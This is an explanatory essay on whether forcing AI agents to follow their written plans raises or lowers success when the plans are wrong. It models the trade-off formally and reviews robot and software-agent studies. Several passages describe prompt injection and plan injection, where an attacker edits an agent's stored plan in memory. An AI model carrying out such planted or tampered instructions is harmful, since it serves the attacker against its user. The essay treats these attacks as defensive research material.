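# When Making an AI Agent Follow Its Own Plan Makes a Wrong Plan Worse

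## What does it mean to hold an agent to its own plan?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, software or a robot body to complete a task. For example, it can open a browser, compare fares and pay for a flight to Lisbon. Many agents write a plan, a list of the steps they will take, before acting. Their actions do not always match the plan, so developers have built mechanisms to make them follow it more closely. These mechanisms help when the plan is right. When the plan is wrong, however, the agent may need to depart from it to reach a good result, and the mechanisms can prevent that.

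Users complain far more often about agents that stray from a plan than about agents that stick to one for too long. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorted 6,623 reports of agent failures posted on Reddit. In 11.5% of them, the agent had left the expected course, for instance by abandoning a plan the user had approved. Only 0.5% described an agent that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. These shares measure what people post about, which may differ greatly from how often each failure happens. The paper also surveyed 73 experienced users, and a failure's rank on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many of them had experienced it. Failure to adapt is probably also harder to notice, because a user who approved a plan and got exactly that plan has little reason to suspect the agent.

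### How agents plan and act

Most agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Writing it out gives the model no new information from the outside world, so a model that starts from a false fact can carry it through every later line.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had the model alternate between thinking and acting so that the results of its actions could inform its reasoning. The model writes a thought, takes an action such as a web search, reads the result (the "observation"), and only then writes its next thought. They expand the agent's set of possible actions, A, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought therefore counts as an action, but it changes only the agent's context, the text the model reads before it produces its next output. Thoughts can contain a plan or revise it. They compare this to a cook who finds there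 is no salt and decides to use soy sauce and pepper instead.

In a plan-then-execute design, the agent writes the whole plan before carrying it out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version in which the plan is a fixed list of tool calls. For example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. Text in the calendar can change what the email contains, but it cannot add a third call. The paper recommends this design as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. But the design also prevents legitimate information from changing the plan. If a calendar entry explained that the boss was on leave and that a deputy needed the schedule, the email would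 still go to the boss.

A common arrangement between these two designs puts the plan in the agent's context as text and has the agent act in a ReAct loop. The agent or a developer may write the plan, and sometimes a user approves it. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a product in which the agent can read files and ask questions while preparing a plan for the user's approval, but cannot modify anything.

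### Why actions drift from plans

A plan in the model's context is just text, and nothing forces the model to follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found that agents with such plans kept their declared steps in order in fewer than half of their runs on three of four benchmarks.

One reason agents depart from their plans is the length of a run. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents whose instructions laid out four phases for fixing a bug: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. They call such a plan "advisory". As a run goes on, error messages, file contents and earlier reasoning accumulate in the context, and the plan at the top becomes one influence among many. Training is another reason. Even with no plan in their instructions,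 the agents went through much of the same four-phase routine, which suggests that they had learned it in training and would fall back on it whatever a plan prescribed.

Agents also choose each action in response to what they have just seen. *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem this causes for agents that answer questions by searching. The agent bases each query on the documents it retrieved last. If those are only partly relevant, each new query moves a little further from the original question.

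Even a model that has worked out the right move may fail to make it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Google's Gemma 2 models play a game in which they chose among buttons with unknown rewards. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, yet in 64% of those cases they pressed the button with the best rewards so far when they should have explored. Those models are small by current standards. More recently, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found the same kind of gap in simple grid worlds, attributing some failures to how models turn available information into action.

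The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares the share of cases in which a model judges correctly but acts wrongly with the share in which it judges wrongly but acts correctly. On tasks that required an external tool, the first share was larger by about 43 percentage points for one large Qwen model and by about 2 points for the version of it that reasons before answering.

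Robots have the further problem of weak motor control. A reasoning vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot from images and text, and writes out its reasoning before it moves. In an example from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), such a model can write "pick up the soup" and then grasp the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, the paper's robot wrote a correct plan every time, and most failures came from its movements.

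All of these are accidents. An agent can also leave its plan because it has noticed something that makes the plan a bad idea. Both count as departures, and they can look the same in a log that records only that a step was skipped.

### Following a plan and having the right plan

Plan faithfulness is the degree to which an agent's actions carry out its stated plan. Plan correctness is whether carrying out the plan under actual conditions would achieve what the user wants. A wrong plan is one that would not achieve this.

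Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable flight to Lisbon. The agent plans to find flights on the right date, choose the Flex fare because it believes that fare is refundable, enter the traveller's details and pay. But the checkout page shows that the ticket is non-refundable. The plan could have gone wrong in several ways.

- Mistaken: Flex was never refundable. It lets passengers change their travel date, and the agent took "flexible" to mean "refundable".
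- Out of date: Flex was refundable when the agent wrote the plan, and the airline changed the conditions before the agent got to checkout.
- Manipulated: the agent had planned to buy a fare that really was refundable, and an attacker edited the stored plan so that it named Flex. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, call this plan injection. The attacker leaves the user's request and the web pages alone and tampers with the plan in the agent's memory.

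More careful planning would have prevented the problem only in the mistaken version. In the out-of-date version, the plan was right when the agent wrote it, and in the manipulated version, the agent planned correctly and then lost its plan. In every version, the checkout page contains the information that could save the booking, and the agent reads it before paying.

Faithfulness and correctness vary independently, which gives four combinations.

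| | Correct plan | Wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| Actions follow the plan | The agent buys a refundable ticket. | The agent buys the Flex ticket, and the user cannot get a refund. |
| Actions depart from the plan | The agent plans to buy a refundable fare but clicks on the cheaper one beside it. | The agent reads the refund notice, goes back and finds another fare. Or it strays for some unrelated reason and fails anyway. |

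The top left cell, where the agent follows a correct plan, is the desired case, though the task can still fail through bad luck, such as a payment system crash. In the bottom left cell, the agent departs from a correct plan and may fail as a result, though some departures are harmless detours that still end in a refundable ticket. The top right cell, where the agent follows a wrong plan, is dangerous partly because the log matches the plan line by line, so everything looks orderly. In the bottom right cell, the agent departs from a wrong plan, and whether this rescues the task depends on why it departed and what it did next.

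Enforcement is any mechanism that makes an agent's actions match its stated plan more often. It moves runs from the bottom row of the table, where the agent departs from its plan, to the top row, where the agent follows it. Enforcement cannot correct a wrong plan, so runs in the right column stay there.

Evaluators often deliberately score faithfulness without considering whether the plan was good. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for grading agents, instructs the model that grades plan adherence to count a skipped step as a failure "regardless of the effect on final output completeness or quality". An agent that read the refund notice and skipped the payment step would lose marks. In the training method from *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026), a model writes a short outline of a mathematics problem before writing its plan. A second model then scores how well the plan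 fits the outline, and it gives a strong plan a lower score if the plan ignores the outline.

Correctness is harder to score because it depends on facts outside the plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists missed prerequisites and ignored constraints among web agents' planning errors, and a plan with such a gap can still read well. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade plans for simulated household tasks from 0 to 3. Within each type of plan, the grades barely correlated with success (0.18 at most), perhaps in part because many plans scored close to the maximum. So a reviewer who finds a plan convincing doesn't learn much about whether it will work.

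### What counts as amplification

Amplification happens when enforcement leads to a worse outcome than the same agent would have reached with the same wrong plan but no enforcement. Agents vary from run to run, so the comparison has to be between averages. V₀(p) is the average value to the user when the agent starts from wrong plan p without enforcement, and V₁(p) is the average with enforcement under otherwise identical conditions. Enforcement amplifies the error if V₁(p) < V₀(p), and the size of the amplification is V₀(p) − V₁(p).

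A hypothetical example shows why the baseline matters. An agent with a correct plan books a refundable flight in 90 of 100 runs. With the Flex plan and no enforcement, it sees the refund notice often enough to succeed in 30. With the Flex plan enforced, it succeeds in 5. The wrong plan alone causes the drop from 90 to 30, and the amplification is the further drop from 30 to 5. Someone who compared only the 90 with the 5 would attribute all 85 lost bookings to enforcement, which caused 25 of them.

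Enforcing a wrong plan therefore does not always cause amplification. If the agent would have ignored the refund notice anyway, enforcement does no additional harm. It can even help if the agent would probably have departed from the plan by doing something worse, like paying for two tickets.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) uses "amplification" in another sense, to describe how damage spreads through the structure of a plan. Its value is 1 when the planned actions are independent of each other and (n + 1)/2 when n actions form a single chain. This amplification is a property of the plan alone, not a comparison between an agent with enforcement and one without.

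### Where enforcement can act

Developers can intervene at several points between the plan and the action.

- Prompt reminders: the software around the model puts the plan back into its context at intervals, every five steps in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.
- Selection among sampled actions: the model proposes several candidate actions and a checker picks the one that best fits the plan, as when Wu and colleagues simulate a robot's candidate movements and execute the one whose outcome matches the written step.
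- Control flow fixed in code: ordinary software, and not the model, decides which step of the plan comes next, which is how the specialised executors of Oota and colleagues work.
- Training rewards: during training the model earns credit for following the plan, for example 2 points for an action that fully complies with the current step, 1 for partial compliance and 0 for none in the scheme of Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*.

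These differ considerably in strength. An agent that has just received a reminder can still back out of the checkout page, but an agent whose code offers only "pay" as the next step cannot. All of them use the plan as the standard for the agent's actions. In the selection method of Wu and colleagues, the alignment score is computed from the predicted observations and the text of the current plan step. The user's original instruction helps generate the candidate movements but is not an input to the score. If the step names the wrong object, the best-scoring movement is the one that picks up that object most reliably.

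Developers can also check the plan itself. Lu and colleagues do so in a later stage of training, when they separately reward the model for plans that are correct and easy to carry out. This takes a second mechanism, with its own errors, because the reward for compliance does not measure the quality of the plan.

### Three kinds of consistency

"Consistency" can refer to three different properties of an agent, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

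Consistency between plan and action is plan faithfulness.

Consistency among samples is agreement between several attempts at the same question. Developers use it in a method called self-consistency, in which they sample several lines of reasoning and take the answer that most of them reach. Yao and colleagues used a version with 21 samples as a baseline. In the flight example, a developer could have the model judge 21 times whether Flex is refundable. If the fare's name misleads the model once, it may well do so in most of the samples, and the majority answer will then support the wrong fare.

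Consistency over time is whether the agent keeps the same plan from start to finish. Replanning means openly changing the plan during the task in response to what the agent observes. This gives up consistency but not faithfulness, because the agent still follows its current plan. Lu and colleagues' agents can rewrite their remaining steps after every observation. A booking agent of this kind could read the refund notice, write a new plan around a different fare and then follow that plan exactly. An agent that bought that different fare without changing its written plan would get the user the same ticket, but its actions would be unfaithful to the plan it had kept.

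It can make sense to keep a plan even when a better one is available, because changing it may disrupt other people or agents who have arranged their work around it. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* derives from its mathematical model that avoiding this disruption is the only reason left to keep the old plan once writing a new one takes no resources.

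## When does holding an agent to its plan raise the chance of success, and when does it lower it?

Whether enforcement raises success overall depends on how often the agent would otherwise have ruined a correct plan by departing from it or recovered from a wrong one, and on how much was at stake. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this trade-off.

### A simple model

Let p be the probability that the plan is right. (In V₀(p), the letter named a particular wrong plan. From here on it is a probability.) Without enforcement, the agent follows a right plan with probability f_g and a wrong plan with probability f_b, where g and b stand for good and bad. Two further quantities measure what following the plan is worth:

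- G is the success gained by following a right plan rather than departing from it. If the agent succeeds in 90% of runs when it follows a right plan and in 30% when it departs, G is 0.6.
- R is the success lost by following a wrong plan rather than departing from it. If the agent succeeds in 45% of runs when it departs from a wrong plan and in 5% when it follows, R is 0.4.

Full enforcement makes the agent follow every plan, so it changes only the runs in which the agent would have departed. A share p(1 − f_g) of all runs are departures from right plans, and each of these gains G on average. A share (1 − p)(1 − f_b) are departures from wrong plans, and each of these loses R. Therefore:

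change in success = p(1 − f_g)G − (1 − p)(1 − f_b)R

Amplification is (1 − f_b)R. The second term of the formula is this amount multiplied by how often plans are wrong.

Holding an agent to its plan raises the average chance of success only when the odds that the plan is right exceed the average loss from enforcing a wrong plan divided by the average gain from enforcing a right one. If the loss is twice the gain, right plans must outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one.

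A weaker mechanism, such as a reminder, prevents only some departures from the plan. If it prevents the same fraction of departures from right and wrong plans, it changes the success rate by that fraction of what full enforcement would, and in the same direction. A developer who is unsure whether enforcement helps can therefore reduce the possible damage by enforcing less, but can't eliminate it that way.

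### Three worked cases

All three cases use G = 0.6 and R = 0.4.

| Case | p | f_g | f_b | Gain on right plans | Loss on wrong plans | Change in success | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans mostly right | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.162 | 0.012 | +0.150 | 0.40 |
| Plans mostly wrong | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.084 | −0.030 | 0.40 |
| Agent departs mainly when it should | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.048 | −0.024 | 0.89 |

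In the top two rows, the agent departs from right and wrong plans equally often, as it would if it lost track of them. The departure rates cancel, so the break-even point depends only on G and R. Enforcement helps this agent even if somewhat more than half of its plans are wrong.

In the bottom row, enforcement lowers success even though four out of five plans are right. This agent departs from 60% of its wrong plans but only 5% of its right ones, so enforcement can gain little by keeping it on the right ones. For enforcement to break even, right plans would have to outnumber wrong ones by eight to one.

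A developer could not see this from the agent's overall rate of following its plans, which is 70% in the top row and 84% in the bottom row. Nine tenths of the departures in the top row are from right plans, while three quarters of those in the bottom row are from wrong plans. A developer looking at logs might therefore mistake the bottom row's 16% of departures for a small remaining defect.

Research on people who take advice from AI systems describes the same problem. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI system that is right two thirds of the time and a person who accepts two thirds of its recommendations. The person makes the right decision every time if they reject exactly the wrong recommendations, but only a third of the time if they reject only correct ones. A person who accepts every recommendation is as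 accurate as the system, just as an agent under full enforcement is only as good as its plans.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes sorting people's decisions about whether to follow advice into four groups, according to whether the advice was correct and whether the person followed it. It also reviews evidence that explanations lead people to accept more of both correct and incorrect advice without helping them tell the two apart. Similarly, enforcing plans without regard to whether they are right makes an agent follow both correct and incorrect plans more often, without helping it tell them apart.

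### How choosing among samples strengthens enforcement

Selecting among sampled actions, as Wu and colleagues do for their robot, can keep an agent close to its plan even when most samples depart from it. Suppose each sampled action matches the current step with probability 0.3. The chance that at least one of K independent samples matches is then 1 − 0.7^K, which is 0.66 for three samples, 0.83 for five and 0.97 for ten. With ten samples, an agent that would have departed from the step 70% of the time does so about 3% of the time.

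The same calculation applies when the planned step is wrong. If the planned step is to pay for the non-refundable ticket, at least one of ten samples will almost certainly be "pay". But the samples will probably also include a better action. If the model proposes going back to the fare list with probability 0.2, at least one of ten samples will do so with probability 0.89. The checker discards this better action because it does not match the plan.

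*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, makes a related distinction between generating a correct solution and finding it among the samples. For some problems, 1% of samples or fewer are correct, and more sampling helps only if a verifier can identify them. A checker that compares actions with the plan doesn't test whether a solution is correct.

A small number of samples can still help. Suppose the agent in the bottom row of the table has a task that depends on a single action. With two samples, its chance of following a right plan rises from 0.95 to 0.9975, which removes nearly all of the harmful departures. Its chance of following a wrong plan rises from 0.4 to only 0.64, so many rescues still happen. The net change in success is +0.004 with two samples, −0.007 with three, and −0.024 with ten, which is about the same as full enforcement. Selection therefore need not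 affect right and wrong plans equally, and more samples can turn a small gain into a loss.

These figures assume that samples are independent, but they often aren't, because they come from the same model given the same context. Suppose the matching probability is 0.6 in half of all situations and zero in the other half. The average is still 0.3, but ten samples produce a match only 50% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for this by letting difficulty vary from problem to problem in its model of repeated sampling. It also accounts for correlated errors among the models that generate answers and among repeated calls to a verifier. The 0.97 is best read as the success rate of selection when the model has at least some chance of following the step in every situation.

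### Unequal stakes and attackers

So far every success has counted the same. To include stakes, G and R can instead measure value to the user, with completing an ordinary task worth 1. R then becomes large if following a wrong plan does irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

In the top row of the table, enforcement does more harm than good once R exceeds 5.4. If R is 10, the change is −0.138, even though nine plans in ten are right. The break-even odds rise in proportion to R, so a developer may reasonably enforce a plan for sorting photographs but not one for deleting them.

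Irreversible harm can also favor enforcement. If the plan says to make a backup before changing a database, an agent that skips the backup may lose everything, which makes G large. R can be negative when an agent that abandons a wrong plan tends to do something worse. Enforcement then helps whether the plan is right or wrong. Whether irreversible harm favors enforcement depends on which action causes it, and this can differ between steps of the same plan.

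Average plan quality is a poor guide when an attacker can choose which plans go wrong. Suppose an agent has the values in the top row, and an attacker corrupts one plan in every hundred. The average p barely changes, but the attacker picks a task where R is 50, perhaps a large bank transfer. Enforcement gains a total of about 14.9 across the other 99 tasks and loses 15 on this one, which cancels the whole benefit.

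The effect of enforcement also depends on where an attack enters. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for systems in which one model plans and another executes, tests attacks at the start of planning, at the start and end of execution, and in the standing instructions of both models. An attack that corrupts the plan lowers p, and enforcement then helps carry out the attacker's version. An attack that tries to pull the executor away from an intact plan lowers f_g, and enforcement helps protect against it. A single estimate of whether enforcement is secure would combine these opposite effects.

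### Where the model's assumptions fail

The formula treats p, f_g, f_b, G and R as separate quantities, but in practice they can move together.

These quantities depend partly on the model. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) studied "skills", packages of instructions and resources that agents load for particular kinds of task. It compared 441 pairs of runs to test the effect of repairing errors in the skills. Weaker models frequently followed the faulty instructions through to the final result, while stronger models worked around many of the problems. If a developer measures f_b on one model and then upgrades, the same enforcement may therefore block more rescues. The upgrade may also improve the plans, which would favor enforcement.

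These quantities also depend on the task. Liu and colleagues found that one of their coding agents, based on GPT-5 mini, often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. This can make averages misleading. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy. Its plans for them are always right, it departs from half of them, and the departures are harmless, so G is zero. On the hard tasks, 40% of plans are right, f_g is 0.9, f_b is 0.7, G is 0.6 and R is 0.4. Calculating the change for each group and then averaging gives −0.024, but averaging the quantities before applying the formula gives +0.010. The second calculation is misleading because it combines the high departure rate on easy tasks with the large loss from departing on hard ones, and no task has both.

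The cause of the plan's error can also matter. An agent that misunderstood the Flex fare when planning may misread the checkout page for the same reason, which would raise f_b. The agent might be quicker to notice a strange step that someone else inserted.

Another assumption is that an agent forced to follow a plan succeeds as often as one that follows it willingly. But an agent might usually leave a right plan only when a website stops responding. Forcing it to keep trying the site would then help very little, even if it almost always succeeds when it follows the plan willingly. G and R therefore have to apply to the runs in which the agent would have left its plan, and ordinary logs don't show how those runs would have gone if it had been forced to stay.

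Finally, the checker can be wrong about whether an action matches the plan. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), on training models to solve mathematics problems, gives the chance that an accepted solution is wrong as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the chance that a sample is correct, ε is the chance that the verifier accepts an incorrect one, and ρ is the share of all samples it accepts. The same formula works for matching actions to a plan, and it shows that an accepted action is more likely to be a false match when the agent rarely samples a matching one. Suppose the checker accepts every true match and 5% of actions that don't match. If 30% of the agent's samples match, about 10% of the accepted actions are false matches. If only 5% of its samples match, 49% are.

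*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar pattern in code generation. A model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go disproportionately to hard tasks, where code that passes the tests is more likely to be faulty. If faulty code does enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero. For an agent, the equivalent is to stop and do nothing, an option the simple model leaves out.

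Enforcing a right plan helps less when the checker accepts actions that don't match the planned step. These false matches are unlikely to protect much against a wrong plan, because an action similar enough to the wrong step to pass the check is probably not the one that would save the booking.

Even people find it difficult to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Oota and colleagues had two annotators examine 100 runs in a simulated household, and the annotators agreed on 71. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper's automatic checker agreed with them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. Smaller judgments are easier. Liu and colleagues asked only which phase of a coding plan a single action belonged to, and two annotators and the automatic labels agreed almost perfectly (0.99 on a related scale). Estimates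 of f_g and f_b for whole plans therefore need wide margins of error.

### An experiment that would measure amplification

A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring the outcomes directly. The experiment gives the same agent right and wrong plans for the same tasks, and runs each plan with enforcement off and on. In the flight-booking example, adding a hypothetical 96 for a right plan under enforcement gives these results per 100 runs:

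| | Enforcement off | Enforcement on |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan | 90 refundable tickets | 96 refundable tickets |
| Wrong plan | 30 refundable tickets | 5 refundable tickets |

Enforcement gains 6 bookings when the plan is right and loses 25 when it is wrong, so it breaks even when 25 of every 31 plans, or about 81%, are right. This experiment doesn't require separate values for f_g, f_b, G or R, but the estimate of p has to come from outside it, because the experimenter chooses how many wrong plans to include.

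Several details of the design would affect the answer:

- Source of the wrong plans: plans that the agent wrote itself are the most realistic, for the reason given above about shared misunderstandings. Plans that have gone out of date or that an attacker has changed need their own groups.
- Sorting the plans: the experimenter should find out which plans are right by carrying them out in separate trial runs. Ratings are a poor substitute, since the plan ratings collected by Oota and colleagues hardly predicted success.
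- Chance to notice: the agent must be able to see evidence of the error before it is too late, as it does on the checkout page. Otherwise there are few rescues for enforcement to prevent.
- Equal resources: both conditions need the same tools, time and number of attempts. If enforcement picks from ten samples, the other condition could draw ten and pick one at random.
- Number of runs: a fall in success from 30% to 18%, which is the amplification in the top two rows of the earlier table, takes roughly 200 runs per cell to detect with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level.

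As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested an agent that takes actions with both right and wrong plans, each enforced and unenforced. Oota and colleagues compare enforced and unenforced plans, but they rate the plans rather than deliberately making some of them wrong. Liu and colleagues vary the plan, but they test reminders, their only form of enforcement, with the standard plan alone, so they never test enforcement with a worse plan.

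Two studies of robots change the written reasoning but do not compare runs with and without enforcement. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gives a robot an instruction that names the wrong object, and compares reasoning based on that instruction with reasoning from a clean run. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) replaces words in a robot's reasoning, such as "grasp" with "release". These edits did not move the robot's actions in the intended direction, and reversing the chosen action in the text affected its movements less than inserting gibberish did. A robot whose actions depend so little on its reasoning has a low f_b, so enforcement could change its actions a lot.

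The closest experiments tested models that answer a question once, without acting. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) trained small models to write better reasoning and to base their answers on it more closely. One model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions rose from 65.1% to 82.1%. When its reasoning was replaced with reasoning for a different question, its accuracy fell by 39.9 percentage points, compared with 32.2 for a model with ordinary training. Paul, West and colleagues count this greater sensitivity as robustness. The larger drop does not measure how much following reasoning more closely amplifies errors in it, because a model that starts with higher accuracy can fall further, and because the training also improved the reasoning itself.

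Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) come closer to all four cells in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*. During training, they corrupt one operation in the model's reasoning, such as changing a minus to a plus, and penalise the model if its answer stays the same. In one example, a problem requires 20 − 8. When they change this to 20 + 8 in the reasoning, an ordinary model still gives the correct answer, 12, while the specially trained model answers 28.

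Akter and colleagues' training was meant to make a model's answers depend on its stated reasoning, and it did. On a set of school mathematics problems, corrupting the reasoning changed 85.1% of the answers that had been correct, compared with 22.4% after ordinary training. Accuracy with uncorrupted reasoning was almost the same, at 80.5% compared with 81.3% for ordinary training. Multiplying these figures shows that the specially trained model kept a correct answer on about 12% of all questions despite the corruption, while the ordinary model did so on about 63%. The training therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 51 percentage points when the reasoning was wrong, and didn't raise it when the model used its own reasoning.

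These numbers do not transfer directly to agents. The corruptions are artificial, and the ordinary model may have kept its answers because it could solve the problems without the written steps. An agent booking a flight can't work out in advance what the checkout page will show, but it can read the page before it pays.

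## What do agents gain when their actions are made to follow their plans?

The best evidence for enforcing plans comes from two sets of experiments. In one, a simulated robot discards movements that would not carry out its written plan. In the other, software takes agents through their plans one step at a time. Both methods raised success, sometimes by a lot. But on familiar tasks the robot's plans were already right, and the largest headline gain among the software agents came from an agent that tried several plans instead of following just one.

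### A robot that checks its movements against its plan

Wu and colleagues call their method SEAL. It controls a reasoning VLA that they trained on demonstrations with written plans attached. Each step of a task goes through five stages:

1. Write: the robot writes out its plan, what it has already done, and the step it needs to do now, such as "pick up the soup".
2. Sample: it generates ten candidate sequences of movements for that step. Each sequence runs until the model produces a marker showing that it is ready to reason again.
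3. Simulate: ten copies of the simulator play out the candidates.
4. Check: GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads images and text, compares pictures from before and after the movement with the written step, and answers yes or no.
5. Act: the robot carries out the first candidate that passes, without waiting for the others.

The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket, with 50 runs per task. This table compares the same robot with and without SEAL.

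| Test | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, three training sets | 86–92% | 94–97% |
| New combinations of skills, smallest training set | 18% | 16% |
| New combinations, middle training set | 23% | 26% |
| New combinations, largest training set | 38% | 53% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or swapped | 91% | 98% |
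| New camera position and background | 25% | 45% |

The 15-point gain on new combinations appeared only after training on the largest and most varied set of demonstrations. In one of these tasks, the robot had to put soup and butter in a basket after practising with each of them but never with both together. Wu and colleagues suggest that a robot with more skills has more ways to stray from a correct plan, which gives SEAL more to fix. After training on the smallest set, SEAL made no real difference, since the gap between 16% and 18% is two runs out of 100.

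The averages also combine tasks with very different results. With the largest training set, SEAL raised success at putting cream cheese and tomato sauce in the basket from 30% to 82%. On the two tasks that involved milk, the robot succeeded in at most 4% of runs with or without SEAL, while a version that writes no plan succeeded in 14% and 24%. The scores alone don't show whether the planning robot wrote bad plans for the milk or just couldn't pick it up. SEAL could do little in either case, because it can only choose among movements that the robot proposes.

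### What the robot result rests on

Every written plan was right on the familiar tasks, so p is 1 in the formula from the previous section. The experiment therefore measures the benefit, (1 − f_g)G, which was between 4 and 8 percentage points, but not how much SEAL would lose when the plan is wrong.

Robots' plans are often but not always right. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a model that reads images and text proposed a correct plan for a robot's task in 93% of episodes. *When Reasoning Helps Action* reports that a self-driving model's written reasoning was correct 75.9% of the time.

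A rough calculation shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose that enforcement raised the success rate by 8 percentage points when the plan was right, the largest gain SEAL achieved on familiar tasks. If 7% of plans were wrong, enforcement would raise average success even if it made the agent fail every time the plan was wrong. If 24.1% were wrong, enforcement would lower average success if it reduced the success rate on wrong plans by more than about 25 points. This calculation treats all failures as equally bad, which is reasonable when failure means a dropped can of soup but not when it could mean a car crash.

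The result also depends on nearly perfect predictions. The robot acted in the same kind of simulator that predicted the outcomes of its movements, and when a candidate passed, the software set all ten copies to that candidate's final state. In effect, the robot tried each step up to ten times and kept the first success. A physical robot would have to predict outcomes with a learned model or a detailed virtual copy of its surroundings, and prediction errors would lead it to accept some bad movements.

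The checker, GPT-4o, also makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that it sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, and did worse when objects hid one another. Their prompt also has it choose the most relevant object if nothing in the picture exactly matches the one named in the step. This helps when the object is partly hidden, but if the plan names something that isn't there, the checker may accept a substitute without flagging the error.

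The paper lists three limitations: the quality of the robot's own proposals, the reliability of the checker, and the added delay (an average step took 347 milliseconds with ten candidates, up from 147 with one). It doesn't list wrong plans, and no later version of the work appears to test them.

### Checking against the user's instruction

A checker can also compare the robot's movements with what the user asked for. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called CoVer-VLA. Small changes in wording can alter what a robot does, so before the robot starts, a model uses the scene to write several versions of the instruction (eight in the experiments). The robot then repeatedly proposes five movements for each version, and a verifier scores all 40 against the user's original instruction. The system picks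 the version with the highest average score, then the highest-scoring movement for that version.

The verifier learned from recorded demonstrations to match each movement with its own image and instruction rather than those from other demonstrations. On simulated tasks with deliberately difficult instructions, CoVer-VLA raised success rates by 16 percentage points in familiar settings and 31 in unfamiliar ones. On two tasks with a physical robot arm, it raised them by 30 and 60 points.

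Kwok and colleagues also had the robot follow one randomly chosen rewording of the instruction, with no verifier. It put an eggplant in a basket in 78% of runs, but put a can of Red Bull on a plate in only 1%. They conclude that some rewordings can badly mislead the robot. A misleading rewording should lead to movements that fit the original instruction poorly, so CoVer-VLA can reject it. SEAL lacks this check because it scores movements only against the written step.

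A robot's movements are easier to check against a written step than against the full instruction. "Pick up the left pot" describes a result that a checker can look for after the first movement, while "put both moka pots on the stove" gives it little to check that early. The two systems ran on different tasks, so their scores don't show whether it works better to check against the step or the instruction. A developer could do both, first checking that the step serves the instruction and then that the movement carries out the step.

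*Verify2Act* checks plans before the robot moves. It uses a learned model to predict the result of each candidate plan and scores that result against the goal. This raised the share of correct plans from 93% to 100%. The other methods tested carried out an incorrect plan in 5–7% of episodes. In a separate test on 42 real scenes, it ranked a correct plan first in 97.6% of them, compared with 6% for random guessing.

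*RoboThink* (2026) also separates errors in the plan from errors in carrying it out. A second model watches the robot and can either give it a new instruction or correct its movements. Each remedy works only for its own kind of error. A nudge to the right can fix a drifting arm, but it won't help a robot that is reaching for the wrong object. A new instruction can fix the goal, but the robot can follow it only from familiar situations, which usually don't include the middle of the wrong task. A robot that has carried out half of a wrong plan may therefore be hard to redirect.

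A plan can also be wrong because it rests on a false description of the scene. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that matching actions to reasoning is necessary but not enough. They trained a critic to check five links in a self-driving model's reasoning:

- whether the description of the scene fits the camera image
- whether the reason for the manoeuvre fits the description
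- whether the chosen manoeuvre fits the reason
- whether the car's path fits the manoeuvre
- whether the path also fits the reason

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane, but the model writes that the road is clear, decides to keep going and does so. Only the comparison with the image reveals the error, because the other four links hold. Foutter and colleagues used the critic's scores as a training reward. In artificial scenes with rare events, the resulting model responded to the changes 1.6 times as well as a leading driving model.

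### How often agents keep to a plan on their own

Oota and colleagues tested software agents using three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, Mind2Web and WebArena consist of tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified uses bugs from real software projects.

They first gave each agent its plan as text and let it act in a ReAct loop, with nothing to enforce the plan. The share of runs that kept every step in order, across the three models, was:

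- ALFWorld: 22–27%
- Mind2Web: 28–45%
- SWE-bench: 12–25%
- WebArena: 42–68%

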